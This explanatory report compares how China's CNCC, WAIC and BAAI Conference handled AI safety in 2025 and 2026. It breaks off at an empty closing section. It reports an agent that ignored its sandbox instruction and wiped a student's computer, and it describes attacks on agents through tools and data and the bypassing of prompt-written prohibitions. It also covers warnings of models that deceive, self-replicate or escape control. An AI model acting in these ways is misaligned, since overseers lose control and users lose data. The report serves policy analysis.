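# The China National Computer Congress as a venue for discussing AI risk, compared with WAIC and the BAAI Conference

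## Who organises and attends CNCC, WAIC and the BAAI Conference

The China National Computer Congress (CNCC, 中国计算机大会) is the annual meeting of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional society of Chinese computer scientists. It takes place each autumn in a different city and covers the whole of computing, although AI now dominates the programme. Two other large Chinese events on AI take place earlier in the year. The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a conference and large exhibition that takes place in Shanghai every July with the backing of the central government. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute that builds its own AI models, hosts the BAAI Conference (智源大会) in Beijing in June.

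All three events had AI safety on the programme in 2026. The weight a talk on the subject carries depends a good deal on who invited the speaker and who attended, and the three events differ in both.

### The CCF and its congress

CCF dates from 1962. It says it has 100,000 paying members, takes no government funding and fills its governing boards through contested elections. Its 2015 membership rules, *中国计算机学会会员条例*, allow anyone who works in computing or a related field to join, including teachers, managers and people in the media. Institutions and students may also join, but students have no vote.

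CCF does without government money but is still subject to state influence. It belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology, according to *About the Society*, its page at the publisher Springer. Its rules on events (CCF, 2020) also make it politically, legally and financially responsible for any event it hosts. That liability gives CCF a reason to review speakers in advance, and CNCC's procedures have allowed it to do so.

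The same rules separate the host, which owns an event, from the local organisers, which carry it out, so the congress can change cities. It met in Harbin in 2025 and in Chengdu in 2026, its first time in Sichuan province, where a state exhibition company and three universities were the local organisers. Local partners also influence the programme. Harbin Institute of Technology, a co-host in 2025, organised more than 40 of that year's forums. A provincial vice-governor spoke at the opening in both years, and the one in Chengdu presented AI as Sichuan's "number one innovation project", according to *2026中国计算机大会在成都开幕* (李 and 王, 2026) in China Youth Daily.

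CNCC has two kinds of panel session. There are usually three plenary forums (大会论坛), which are for the whole congress, and there are well over a hundred themed forums (专题论坛), which run in parallel.

The programme committee starts planning a plenary forum by choosing its convener. Chen Xilin, who chaired the committee in 2026, told reporters at a press conference that a convener's influence in the field and knowledge of it determine the forum's quality, according to *2026中国计算机大会定了，12位院士演讲，腾讯阿里百度、小米京东都来了* (2026), a report by the technology outlet 智东西. The plenary forums' three subjects that year were the safety of AI agents (systems that plan and act through software tools with little step-by-step human direction), the future of the software industry, and what people should study and do in an age of AI.

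Themed forums come partly from below. The most detailed description of the procedure is an old one, CCF's *CNCC2017技术论坛申请指南* (2017), a guide for applicants from a year when CCF planned only 30 forums. It worked like this:

- Anyone could propose a subject and a chair, and the programme committee approved or refused the proposal. The committee could also set subjects of its own.
- The chair of an approved forum invited the speakers, with some preference for technical people from companies.
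- Speakers sent in abstracts a month ahead. The committee could reject a speaker, but had to give a reason.
- Sponsors' speakers came through the congress committees, and the forum chair could not turn them down.

Each talk was to last about 20 minutes, and every forum was to include at least an hour of discussion. CCF may have changed the details since, but the basic design has survived. In 2026 the organisers combined invitations with an open call and received 208 applications, Cui Peng, the forum committee's academic chair, said in 成都商报's *国内计算机领域规格最高盛会即将在蓉举行，百余场论坛聚焦计算AI前沿* (2026). Forums with a local Chengdu character had priority. Because some forums were invited, the acceptance rate cannot be calculated from the number of applications.

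The committee also decides the themes under which forums apply. There were eleven in 2026, including "AI safety and governance" (AI安全与治理), and Cui said that the list was meant to serve national strategy as well as reflect the research frontier. So policy does shape the programme at the level of themes. A themed forum on AI risk is evidence that some group of researchers wanted to hold it and that the committee had no objection, but it is weak evidence of what CCF as a body thinks. The choice of a plenary subject is somewhat stronger evidence, because the committee chooses only three.

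### The 2026 congress in numbers

The Chengdu congress ran from 21 to 24 October 2026 and had more than 11,000 registrations, 17 invited talks, 3 plenary forums and 167 themed forums (杨, 2026, *第二十三届中国计算机大会在成都开幕*, China Science Daily). Some earlier announcements gave 143 themed forums because they left out 24 tutorials that the larger figure includes. The previous year's congress in Harbin had 154 themed forums.

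The themed forums had 789 speakers from about 260 organisations. About 12% of them (92 speakers) came from companies, and company experts chaired 25 forums. Companies had a larger share of the main stage, where six of the 16 invited speakers whom 智东西 listed held posts at companies such as Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba. The low share in the forums matters for AI risk because companies develop most of the strongest models, so a CNCC forum on the subject will mostly consist of academics discussing systems that other people build.

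Companies may be better represented in the audience. CCF's *CNCC2020概要* (2020), an overview of an earlier congress, reports that companies made up more than 40% of the organisations that took part in 2019. This figure counts organisations rather than people, so a university that sent two hundred students would count once.

A speaker at a CNCC themed forum addresses a seminar-sized or lecture-sized group of specialists. Only the invited talks and plenary forums have the whole congress as their potential audience. In 2020 CCF spread the themed forums over three afternoons. If the Chengdu congress did the same, nearly 50 forums ran at once, excluding the tutorials held a day earlier, and an even split of everyone registered would have put about 230 people in each. Attendance was surely uneven, and some registrants will have been in the exhibition or the corridor instead.

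Online audience figures are much larger, with Harbin Institute of Technology reporting that 4.85 million people watched the 2025 congress by livestream. This figure is not comparable with Chengdu's 11,000 registrations. Each registration is one person, whereas online totals commonly count each opening of a stream, however briefly it is watched, so one student who looks into five forums may count five times. CCF reported the two separately for 2019, with over 8,000 attendees and over 20,000 views. For 2020, when the pandemic pushed part of the congress online, it forecast more than 50,000 "participants", which shows how much the total depends on the definition. The like-for-like comparison is between 8,000 attendees in 2019 and 11,000 registrations in 2026, which suggests steady growth.

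Foreign participation is modest and mostly through sister societies. Computing societies from the United States, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong sent delegations to Chengdu. The summaries of the bilateral meetings in CCF (2026) cover professional certification, young engineers and the renewal of cooperation agreements. Two of the 16 listed invited speakers, Josef Kittler at Surrey and Fu Xiaoming at Göttingen, work at universities abroad. The forum titles in the 2020 overview are in Chinese, and English appears mainly in the titles of a few invited talks. Foreign specialists in AI safety would not come across CNCC in their ordinary work.

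Feng Dengguo, the chair of CNCC in 2026, said that ordinary academic conferences answer the question "what did I do", while CNCC has to answer "where should we go", according to *计算领域该往哪里走？* (计, 2026), a report from the Beijing press conference. A conference devoted to the second question would be a natural place to argue about the risks of AI, but only part of CNCC's programme addresses it. The organisers sorted the 167 themed forums into 24 tutorials, 101 sessions on recent research and 42 debates, and assigned the question of direction to the debates, which make up a quarter of the total. Most of CNCC still consists of researchers presenting their work to each other, along with the prize-giving, board meetings and recruitment that any large society fits into its annual gathering.

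### WAIC: a trade fair and a diplomatic summit

WAIC began in 2018, the year after China's first national AI development plan. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces how it has followed state policy since then, first Shanghai's industrial plans and later Beijing's proposals for global governance. Reflecting this shift, it was renamed the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in 2024 (China Daily, 2025). The trade-fair directory Jufair lists the Ministry of Foreign Affairs among the co-hosts, a role that fits a summit better than an academic meeting.

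Premier Li Qiang gave the WAIC keynote in 2025 to more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions, according to *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (Wang, 2025). Xi Jinping gave it in 2026. Guests that year included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General (Shanghai Cooperation Organization, 2026). A vice-mayor of Shanghai called the conference China's first high-level diplomatic event in AI.

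Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 1,568 experts attended from 17 to 20 July, more than a quarter of them (432) foreign guest speakers. The general public came in far greater numbers. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports over 400,000 on-site visitors, 1,117 exhibiting companies and intended purchases of 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion). Zhu's *WAIC closes with record attendance, major AI announcements* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition, held from 26 to 28 July, had already set a visitor record.

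The crowds at WAIC hardly mix. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, attended in 2026 and described the event in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments. Visitors packed the exhibition hall to look at humanoid robots, while officials and academics gave the leadership speeches in a separate building across the street, in careful language that companies would study for guidance. Smaller sub-forums discussed the governance of AI agents. WAIC matters for the discussion of AI risk because of the leadership speeches, and its total of 400,000 visitors doesn't show how many people heard anything about the subject.

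### The BAAI Conference: a research institute's showcase

The BAAI Conference is the closest of the three to a specialist AI meeting. BAAI was founded in 2018 and has released more than 200 open models. Its president presented the institute's research progress at the opening of the eighth conference, held on 12 and 13 June 2026. According to BAAI's press release, carried by Barchart (2026), the conference had more than 10,000 participants on site and over 5 million viewers online, with more than 200 leading scholars and over 40 founders, chief executives and chief scientists of AI companies.

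Two foreign winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, gave keynotes: the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Speakers also came from Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT, according to 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). The programme concentrated on AI agents and on world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Compared with CNCC, the conference has a narrower subject, many more people who run AI companies, and a host with its own stake in model development.

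### The three side by side

| | CNCC | WAIC | BAAI Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | CCF, a membership society | Ministry of Foreign Affairs among the co-hosts | BAAI, a research institute |
| First year | 2003 | 2018 | |
| 2026 place and dates | Chengdu, 21–24 October | Shanghai, 17–20 July | Beijing, 12–13 June |
| On site, 2026 | over 11,000 registered | over 400,000 visitors | over 10,000 participants |
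| Online, 2026 | | over 3 billion views | over 5 million viewers |
| Forums, 2026 | 3 plenary, 167 themed | 158 | |
| Speakers and experts, 2026 | 789 in themed forums | 1,568 experts | over 200 scholars, over 40 company leaders and chief scientists |
| Foreign presence, 2026 | delegations from computing societies | 432 guest speakers | speakers from over 20 institutions |
| 2025 edition | Harbin, 22–25 October; 154 themed forums; 4.85 million livestream viewers | Shanghai, 26–28 July; over 1,200 guests at the opening | |
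| Sources | 杨; 计; 智东西; Harbin Institute of Technology; 李 and 王 | Shanghai Municipal Government; China Daily; Wang; Zhu; Jufair | Barchart; 环球网 |

Nearly all these figures come from the hosts, who have reason to overstate them, or from journalists repeating them. Even so, CNCC and the BAAI Conference are clearly similar in size, with a little over ten thousand people each, and WAIC has no more panels than CNCC. The more reliable differences are in who convenes each event and who can be expected to act on what they hear there. That audience consists of ministers and foreign delegations at WAIC, model developers at the BAAI Conference, and teachers, students and engineers from across Chinese computing at CNCC.

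### What "anquan" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a forum on "AI anquan" at these conferences may be about accidents, hacking, the control of online content, or AI systems that escape human direction.

The title of the 2026 plenary forum on agents, for example, can be translated equally well as "safety challenges" or "security challenges". According to 杨, the panel discussed subjects ranging from identity authentication to the risk of losing control when companies adopt agents on a large scale. Authentication is ordinary computer security, because a bank needs to know whose agent is requesting a transfer. Loss of control is a safety problem, since an agent can do damage without an attacker. Related words are just as ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in the DigiChina collection that "controllability"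 (可控) in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Frontier AI risk is a much narrower idea. It means severe harm from the most capable general AI systems, either because someone misuses them, for instance in a cyber or biological attack, or because people can no longer direct, correct or stop them. Much of what appears under *anquan* at a computing congress falls outside this definition. Some cases are harder to classify. An office agent that deletes a company's files has in a sense gone out of control, and a Chinese speaker may well use the same word (失控) for it as for an AI system that no one can shut down. Readers can't tell from a forum's title which of these its speakers meant, so they need the abstract or, better, a record of what was said.

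## What CNCC's programmes and speakers say about AI risk

Two parts of the 2026 programme were specifically about AI risk, the "AI safety and governance" theme for themed forums and the plenary forum on the "security challenges of agents" (智能体的安全挑战).

It is unclear how many of the 167 themed forums came under the safety theme. 智东西 and 杨 both give only the total, which averages about 15 forums for each of the eleven themes. 杨 mentions that forums on agent security and on AI safety governance met on the afternoon of 22 October, after the plenary, but gives no titles or organisers.

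Counting sessions by theme would miss some relevant ones. Agents had their own theme in 2026, so a forum on agent security could have been listed under either agents or security. The session previews on *CNCC2026*, a topic page by the technology news site 雷峰网, include a forum on the mathematical foundations of large models, with the mathematician Xu Zongben among the speakers. One of its questions was where such models fail. That question also matters to people who work on AI safety, although the forum sounds closer to machine learning theory.

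### The plenary forum on agents

According to 智东西, Chen Xilin, the programme committee's chair, told reporters that the plenary was about how to use AI well and how to use it safely and without worry. This is a user's view of the problem, in which the agent is a product that people want to rely on and the question is what has to be true before they can.

Ren Kui, one of the three conveners Chen named for the three plenary forums, presumably convened this one, since he helps run a state key laboratory on blockchain and data security at Zhejiang University. 杨 reports that besides authentication and the risk of losing control in companies, the guests discussed responsibility, support from network architecture, safety evaluation and the rebuilding of security systems.

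The fullest account of individual speakers' remarks is *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李新玲, 2026) in China Youth Daily. It covers Ren and five others but doesn't identify the session in which each spoke. The five are a police researcher who works on identity, a network architecture specialist, a scientist from a model evaluation laboratory, and two senior security people from companies. Their fields closely match 杨's list of subjects, so most or all of them were probably on the panel.

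Ren began from what has changed. Agents act in a computing environment where chatbots only exchanged text, they carry out long tasks where earlier systems produced one answer, and they keep running on their own. He saw growing security problems in four areas:

- identity and interaction
- reasoning and planning
- memory and data
- tools and execution

Filtering a model's answers does little about most of these. For instance, an agent that mistakes an impostor for its owner may transfer money while producing polite text.

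Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a case from his own group. A student told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can do no harm outside. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data on it. 李新玲 takes the case as evidence that agents can break through isolation, which may be too strong. The agent may have escaped from a working sandbox, or it may already have had access to the whole computer and did not follow an instruction about where to work. The second would be a much more ordinary failure, with the well-known remedy of not giving the agent that access. The published account is too short to tell which happened.

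Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, said that agents are clever but childish, which makes them extremely easy to mislead, and that people in security never worry about how bad an agent is. He said attackers can reach agents through the knowledge bases, databases and tools behind them. He attributed part of the problem to the ambiguity of ordinary language, which makes it hard to say exactly where an agent's authority ends when its instructions are written that way. He urged particular caution in finance and medicine.

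Wei disagrees with many researchers who study frontier AI risk, who worry about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal even without an attacker or malice. Wei's position is reasonable for the agents that Ant's customers use now, for which manipulation by outsiders is the more immediate danger. It is less reassuring about later systems, because making an agent harder to fool doesn't make it more likely to pursue its users' goals.

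Xiao Yajun, a deputy head of cybersecurity and privacy at Huawei, came closer to that worry. Xiao said that agents may form unprecedented "ultra-complex systems", and that the biggest challenge is to keep them truly within the bounds people have set. The statement is general, and 李新玲 does not report how Huawei would meet that challenge.

Hu Xia, of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sorted the risks into two classes. Endogenous risks come from the model itself, such as hallucination (confident false output) and the opacity of its workings. Derived risks come from how people use it, such as mounting attacks with agents or misusing them in high-risk fields. He compared protection to a car's seat belt, in that both the technology and the user's awareness of danger matter. The division is useful for deciding whether developers or users should act, but Xu Ke's case does not fit it neatly, because nobody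 misused the agent and neither hallucination nor opacity quite describes an agent working on the wrong machine.

Yu Rui, a researcher at the Ministry of Public Security's First Research Institute, spoke about responsibility. He wants a digital identity system that lets others identify an agent, verify it and trace what it did. He argued that an agent cannot bear legal liability, so liability has to rest with the people, organisations or platforms behind it. The two proposals are connected, because a court can hold an agent's owner responsible only if it can find out who the owner is.

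In 李新玲's account, none of the six mentioned that an AI system might deceive its developers or resist being switched off. They discussed agents that companies are already installing, as the plenary's organisers had asked them to.

### The "four no's" and loss of control

One speaker at the congress did go further. 李新玲 ends with a rule from a congress talk (大会报告) that pairs four things an AI may do with four that it may not:

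- It may plan on its own, but may not rewrite its final goals.
- It may improve itself, but may not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources, but may not expand them on its own.
- It may call tools, but may not widen its own permissions.

李新玲 doesn't name the speaker. If the phrase refers to the invited talks, there were 17 candidates, 16 of whom 智东西 had listed before the congress. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University, a cybersecurity specialist, and Tang Jie of Tsinghua, who works on large models, are obvious possibilities. But their fields alone are not enough to identify either as the speaker.

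The four prohibitions cover many of the steps that could lead to loss of control, in the sense used in discussions of frontier AI. A system that rewrites its own goals is no longer under anyone's direction. One that approves its own upgrades can change faster than people can check it, and extra resources and permissions make any system harder to stop. Researchers have long argued that an AI would have some reason to seek these things because they help with almost any goal. The "four no's" were evidently proposed with the same problem in mind.

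None of the rule's clauses requires an AI to accept correction or shutdown. An agent could keep its original goals, resources and permissions, and still use those permissions to hinder an operator who tried to turn it off. The speaker would also let AI systems improve themselves as long as someone else approves the change, but that safeguard depends on how well the reviewer understands it.

Some of the four clauses would also be much easier to enforce than others. Limits on resources and permissions are old tools of computer security, and software outside the agent can impose them regardless of the agent's goals. A neural network's goals, so far as it has any, come out of training and are spread through its parameters, so an administrator has no file to lock. Wei's complaint about ordinary language would apply to a prohibition written into the agent's instructions. At a Shanghai conference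 in September, he cited research in which about 80% of such prohibitions could be bypassed, according to *如何管行为、管关系？外滩大会纵论智能体安全坐标与责任边界* (张, 2026). The "four no's" are best read as aims for developers, and the engineering for the first two is still largely missing.

The milder use of the Chinese word 失控 (loss of control) is easy to find. *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (赖 and 黄, 2026) reports that Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, used it at an internet security conference in mid-2026 for agents whose decisions go astray, so that they act unexpectedly. *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (关, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise on AI safety, monitors loss of control as one of five frontier risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and harmful manipulation. Grouping it with these risks suggests the stronger meaning. The plenary's item about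 businesses adopting agents at scale sounds closer to Zhao's use, and the "four no's" sound closer to Concordia AI's.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Agent safety had a smaller role at the 2025 congress in Harbin than it did a year later, when it had its own plenary forum. Harbin Institute of Technology lists large-model development and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical systems) among the 2025 plenary subjects. During the congress, the university and its partners released two reports, one on evaluating the content that large models generate and one on the development and safety of agents.

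The safety theme for themed forums, however, probably existed in 2025 too. Cui Peng of the forum committee listed the year's theme changes for reporters, and safety was not among them, according to 智东西. Industry applications and data science were new, agents had become separate from robotics, and vision, multimodal AI and world models now shared one theme. These changes would account for the whole increase from nine themes to eleven if vision and multimodal AI had been separate before.

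Cui said the new agents theme was added because nobody in computing had been able to avoid the subject since the start of 2026. The plenary forum very likely came about for the same reason, with the computing profession taking up agent security after agents spread and began to delete people's files. That is a good reason to hold a forum, but it is weak evidence that concern about frontier risk had grown within CCF. The comparison also covers only two years, and the 2023 and 2024 congresses may well have had forums on model safety, alignment or ethics.

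### The Xiuhu meeting on embodied AI

CCF also discusses safety outside its annual congress. Its Xiuhu meetings (秀湖会议) are small, invitation-only workshops, and the twenty-first brought together more than 20 specialists on the safety of embodied AI. *具身智能安全* (陆, 黄, 郑 et al., 2025) summarises the meeting talk by talk, in far more detail than any newspaper report on a CNCC forum.

The meeting had 23 talks across five sessions: an overview, algorithms and control, cyber-physical systems, multimodal AI and alignment, and networks and data. Only two speakers came from companies, one from the robot maker Unitree and one from Tencent. The last four sessions also included a group discussion that produced a list of agreed points.

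More than half of the talks were mainly about attackers or leaks of private data. Several speakers argued that robots are distinctive because an attack on them can cross between the digital and the physical world. Ji Xiaoyu of Zhejiang University described how an attacker can aim a sound, light or electromagnetic signal at a robot's sensors, motors or power supply, and combine it with a known weakness in the robot's algorithms. The robot then misperceives its surroundings or moves dangerously. Ji called the dangerous movement a body out of control (肉身失控), using "out of control" in yet another sense, for a machine that someone has hijacked. Ji preferred designing protection into the sensors from the start to adding patches later.

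The session on alignment came closer to the concerns of frontier safety research. Yang Yaodong of Peking University distinguished endogenous safety, where a model follows human values of its own accord when it makes real decisions, from exogenous safety, where it withstands attacks and unfamiliar situations. (Hu Xia used "endogenous" differently at CNCC, for the risks of hallucination and opacity.) Yang added that a robot's model also has to align with physical feedback, and the group adopted both requirements. The addition makes sense for robots, since a kitchen robot with good values can still scald someone if it misjudges the weight of a kettle. But it stretches "alignment" to include competence, so a research programme on alignment in this sense could make good progress without addressing what an AI system is trying to do.

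Tian Chen of Nanjing University gave the only talk about humanity as a whole. Tian argued that once AI systems can act physically, humans may no longer be the only dominant intelligence on Earth. Tian cited Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer known for warning about AI's dangers, and warned of mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth and a potential threat to human survival. Tian wanted researchers to study not only the safety of individual systems but also how intelligent systems and human society can be safe together.

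Little of this reached the meeting's conclusions, which don't mention human survival. The participants agreed that embodied AI is the most likely path to artificial general intelligence, that losing control of such a system would have serious consequences, and that safety research and evaluation standards were needed soon. They also wanted protection for people who interact with robots, and cooperation across disciplines on liability, regulation and ethics. They recommended a safety framework with standards and a testing platform, domestic production of key hardware and software, and closer ties between industry, research and teaching. The recommendation on domestic production has more to do with supply chains and China's international influence than with accidents, which shows how broadly a single document can use *anquan*.

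### Sorting the sessions

The table sorts the material by kind of risk, and splits loss of control into the everyday and the frontier sense.

| | CNCC 2025 | CNCC 2026 | Xiuhu meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and data protection | | Ren on weak points; Wei on misled agents; Hu on agents used in attacks | more than half of the talks |
| Content | report on evaluating generated content | Hu on hallucination | part of a talk on large models, on automatic review of their output |
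| Ethics and law | | Yu on identity and liability | human values; liability for accidents |
| Loss of control, everyday sense | | Xu's wiped computer; Xiao on keeping agents within bounds | robots that fail or are hijacked |
| Loss of control, frontier sense | | the "four no's" | Tian's talk |

The table omits the 2025 report on agents and the 2026 themed forums on safety because their titles and subjects would fit several rows. A forum on "AI safety governance", for example, might cover content rules or systems that resist shutdown. The omitted items could change the overall pattern, especially the forums, which together must have had many more speakers than the plenary.

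Only fragments are public, even from the sessions that the press covered. 李新玲 gives most speakers two or three sentences, and a journalist is more likely to report the wiped computer than a slide on access control. The coverage includes almost no disagreement, so readers can't tell whether anyone on the panel told Wei that clever agents could become dangerous without being misled, or asked Hu where Xu's agent belonged in his scheme. The Xiuhu summary is longer but has the same weakness. 陆 and colleagues describe some of the discussions as heated but record only what everyone agreed on.

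A new volume of forum papers may provide a better record of the congress. CCF plans to publish it electronically in March or April 2027, through the publisher's website and CCF's digital library, according to 智东西. If the safety forums contribute, their papers should show which kinds of risk the speakers had in mind, though they are less likely to include the audience's questions.

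## What WAIC, the BAAI Conference and other forums produce on AI safety

CNCC mainly produces talks, while WAIC's output also includes diplomatic declarations, company pledges and tests of AI models. Outsiders can check some of these a year later, which is rarely possible with a talk.

### WAIC in 2024 and 2025

At WAIC 2024, Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks and Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, according to Concordia AI. No official of Li's rank had attended before. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, told the conference that AI was like a new species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

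The 2025 conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), those on safety include:

- risk assessments and emergency response
- shared platforms for safety tests, with mutual recognition of the results
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- more research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
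- safety guidelines for open-source communities

Mutual recognition is probably the hardest of these, because a government would have to trust tests that another country ran. The plan came out under WAIC's name rather than the central government's, and no ministry took public responsibility for it, so Concordia AI considered its practical effect uncertain.

WAIC also held its first plenary devoted to safety in 2025, organised by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The British and American institutes test models themselves, but Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China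 abroad and leaves testing to its members.

At the plenary, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said several institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support. No official had publicly confirmed this before.

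The plenary's most concrete product was a revised set of company safety commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT, had released the first version in December 2024 with 17 signatories. The five commitments on safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure and transparency stayed the same. The sixth had been about frontier safety research and now also covered preventing risks in "frontier fields". It didn't define those risks, so it is hard to see how a company could break this commitment. The revision also added a seventh commitment, on international dialogue.

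Even the list of signatories is unclear. Concordia AI reports that five companies joined the original 17, which included the model developer DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. Both accounts could be right if the alliance added the new names to the old list on its website without asking the first 17 to sign again.

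Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued in his speech at the main forum that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself. He said that once AI runs its own training, it will develop faster, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. He also expected that rushing AI into use would weaken human oversight, even if it gave a company or country a temporary lead. His warning is notable because he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before and had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier. However, safety took up only one slide of the talk, and the briefing may not have covered the same risks.

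The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, contributed the most technical material. It and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, and a companion report describes tests of 18 leading models against the framework's warning thresholds. The risks included cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve a goal. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step because some of these risks had received little attention in earlier Chinese work.

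The strongest safety statement in Shanghai that week came from a separate meeting, the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held from 22 to 25 July, just before WAIC. The series brings together leading Chinese and foreign scientists. 环球网's *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025) names the hosts as the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, the Safe AI Forum and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Signatories of the resulting Shanghai Consensus included Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They warned that future systems may deceive people and escape control. They called for safety assurances from developers, verifiable red lines for AI behaviour and research on systems that are safe by design.

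The group's 2024 Beijing statement had dealt more with governance and preventing misuse. Misuse became the main subject when the scientists met in London in April 2026. In their statement, they warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

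### Xi's keynote and the forums of 2026

Xi Jinping used the term "loss of control" (失控) in his WAIC keynote, his first known reference to such risks from AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati in the DigiChina collection. He had warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that Xi also asked for new AI laws, technical systems to monitor risk, and emergency response mechanisms in the speech. She expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies can release.

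It is less clear which risks Xi had in mind. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders necessarily share the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. She sees one possible hint of that concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. The two classes of risk that Hu Xia described at CNCC three months later look much the same. Hu may have adopted the official vocabulary, or Xi's speechwriters may have taken it from researchers.

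*中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026) reports that Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) divided safety work into three levels at WAIC's Scientific Frontiers Forum on 17 July. Law and punishment make people afraid to do harm, constraints in the algorithms make an AI unable to do it, and alignment makes the AI unwilling. Xiong said most work was still at the first level. At the same forum, Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, argued that patches and external guardrails no longer work, because a model that can reason and plan can find the gaps in them and use strategic deception.

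Speakers at the same forum debated open models, which anyone can download. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge proposed removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data, because it is very hard to remove from a model later. He also wanted cloud companies to check users' identities and give only trusted people access to high-risk capabilities. These controls would not stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, so filtering the training data matters more for open models.

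The Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum on 19 July brought together more than 20 experts. According to *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (王 and 高, 2026), the organisers released five pieces of research. One was version 2.0 of Concordia AI's risk monitor, which tracks five frontier risks across more than 80 models from 16 companies. A database of over 200 tests for such risks was also released at the forum, along with a draft report, open for comment, on responding to emergencies caused by frontier AI.

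The monitor covers an average of at least five models per company, so readers should be able to compare successive versions as well as competitors' models without relying on a developer's own account. But Concordia AI does not build these models and presumably has to test them from outside, with less access than their developers.

Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University warned against concentrating on the model. He told 关 that an agent also depends on data, tools, permissions and business processes, and that a fault in any of them can set off a chain of problems. Bengio was concerned that safeguards may not improve as fast as capabilities.

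Academics also publish work for WAIC. Fudan University prepared two reports for another of the 2026 forums. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (姚 and colleagues, 2026) reviews governance trends since the Action Plan, and *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨庆峰 and colleagues, 2026) covers the ethics of superintelligence.

### Doubts about implementation

A month before WAIC 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by how seriously top leaders took frontier safety at the conference and whether concrete commitments followed. Leaders have since begun to speak about frontier safety much more seriously, but there has been less progress on commitments. In 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers, and none of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them.

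*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, gives two different impressions of the conference. Alvin Wang Graylin writes that China's leading model developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still focus on information security and content. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little headway with them. Several people told him that American chip restrictions harm safety by leaving developers less computing power for tests. That may be true, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips.

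Paul Triolo was much more impressed. He argues that China is building a network of safety institutions, so foreign observers were wrong to look for a single institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops methods and software for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to govern them. Triolo concedes there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions.

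These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin mostly describes the companies that build models, while Triolo mostly describes the institutions that evaluate them. A better evaluation network would answer Graylin's doubts only if a bad result could delay a release, and neither writer gives an example of this happening.

Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at WAIC in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. Its agenda is mostly training and infrastructure for developing countries, and no major Western democracy has joined. China can evidently turn a WAIC proposal into an institution within a year, so if the Action Plan's joint safety tests still have no agency behind them, the reason is more likely low priority than lack of time.

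### The BAAI Conference

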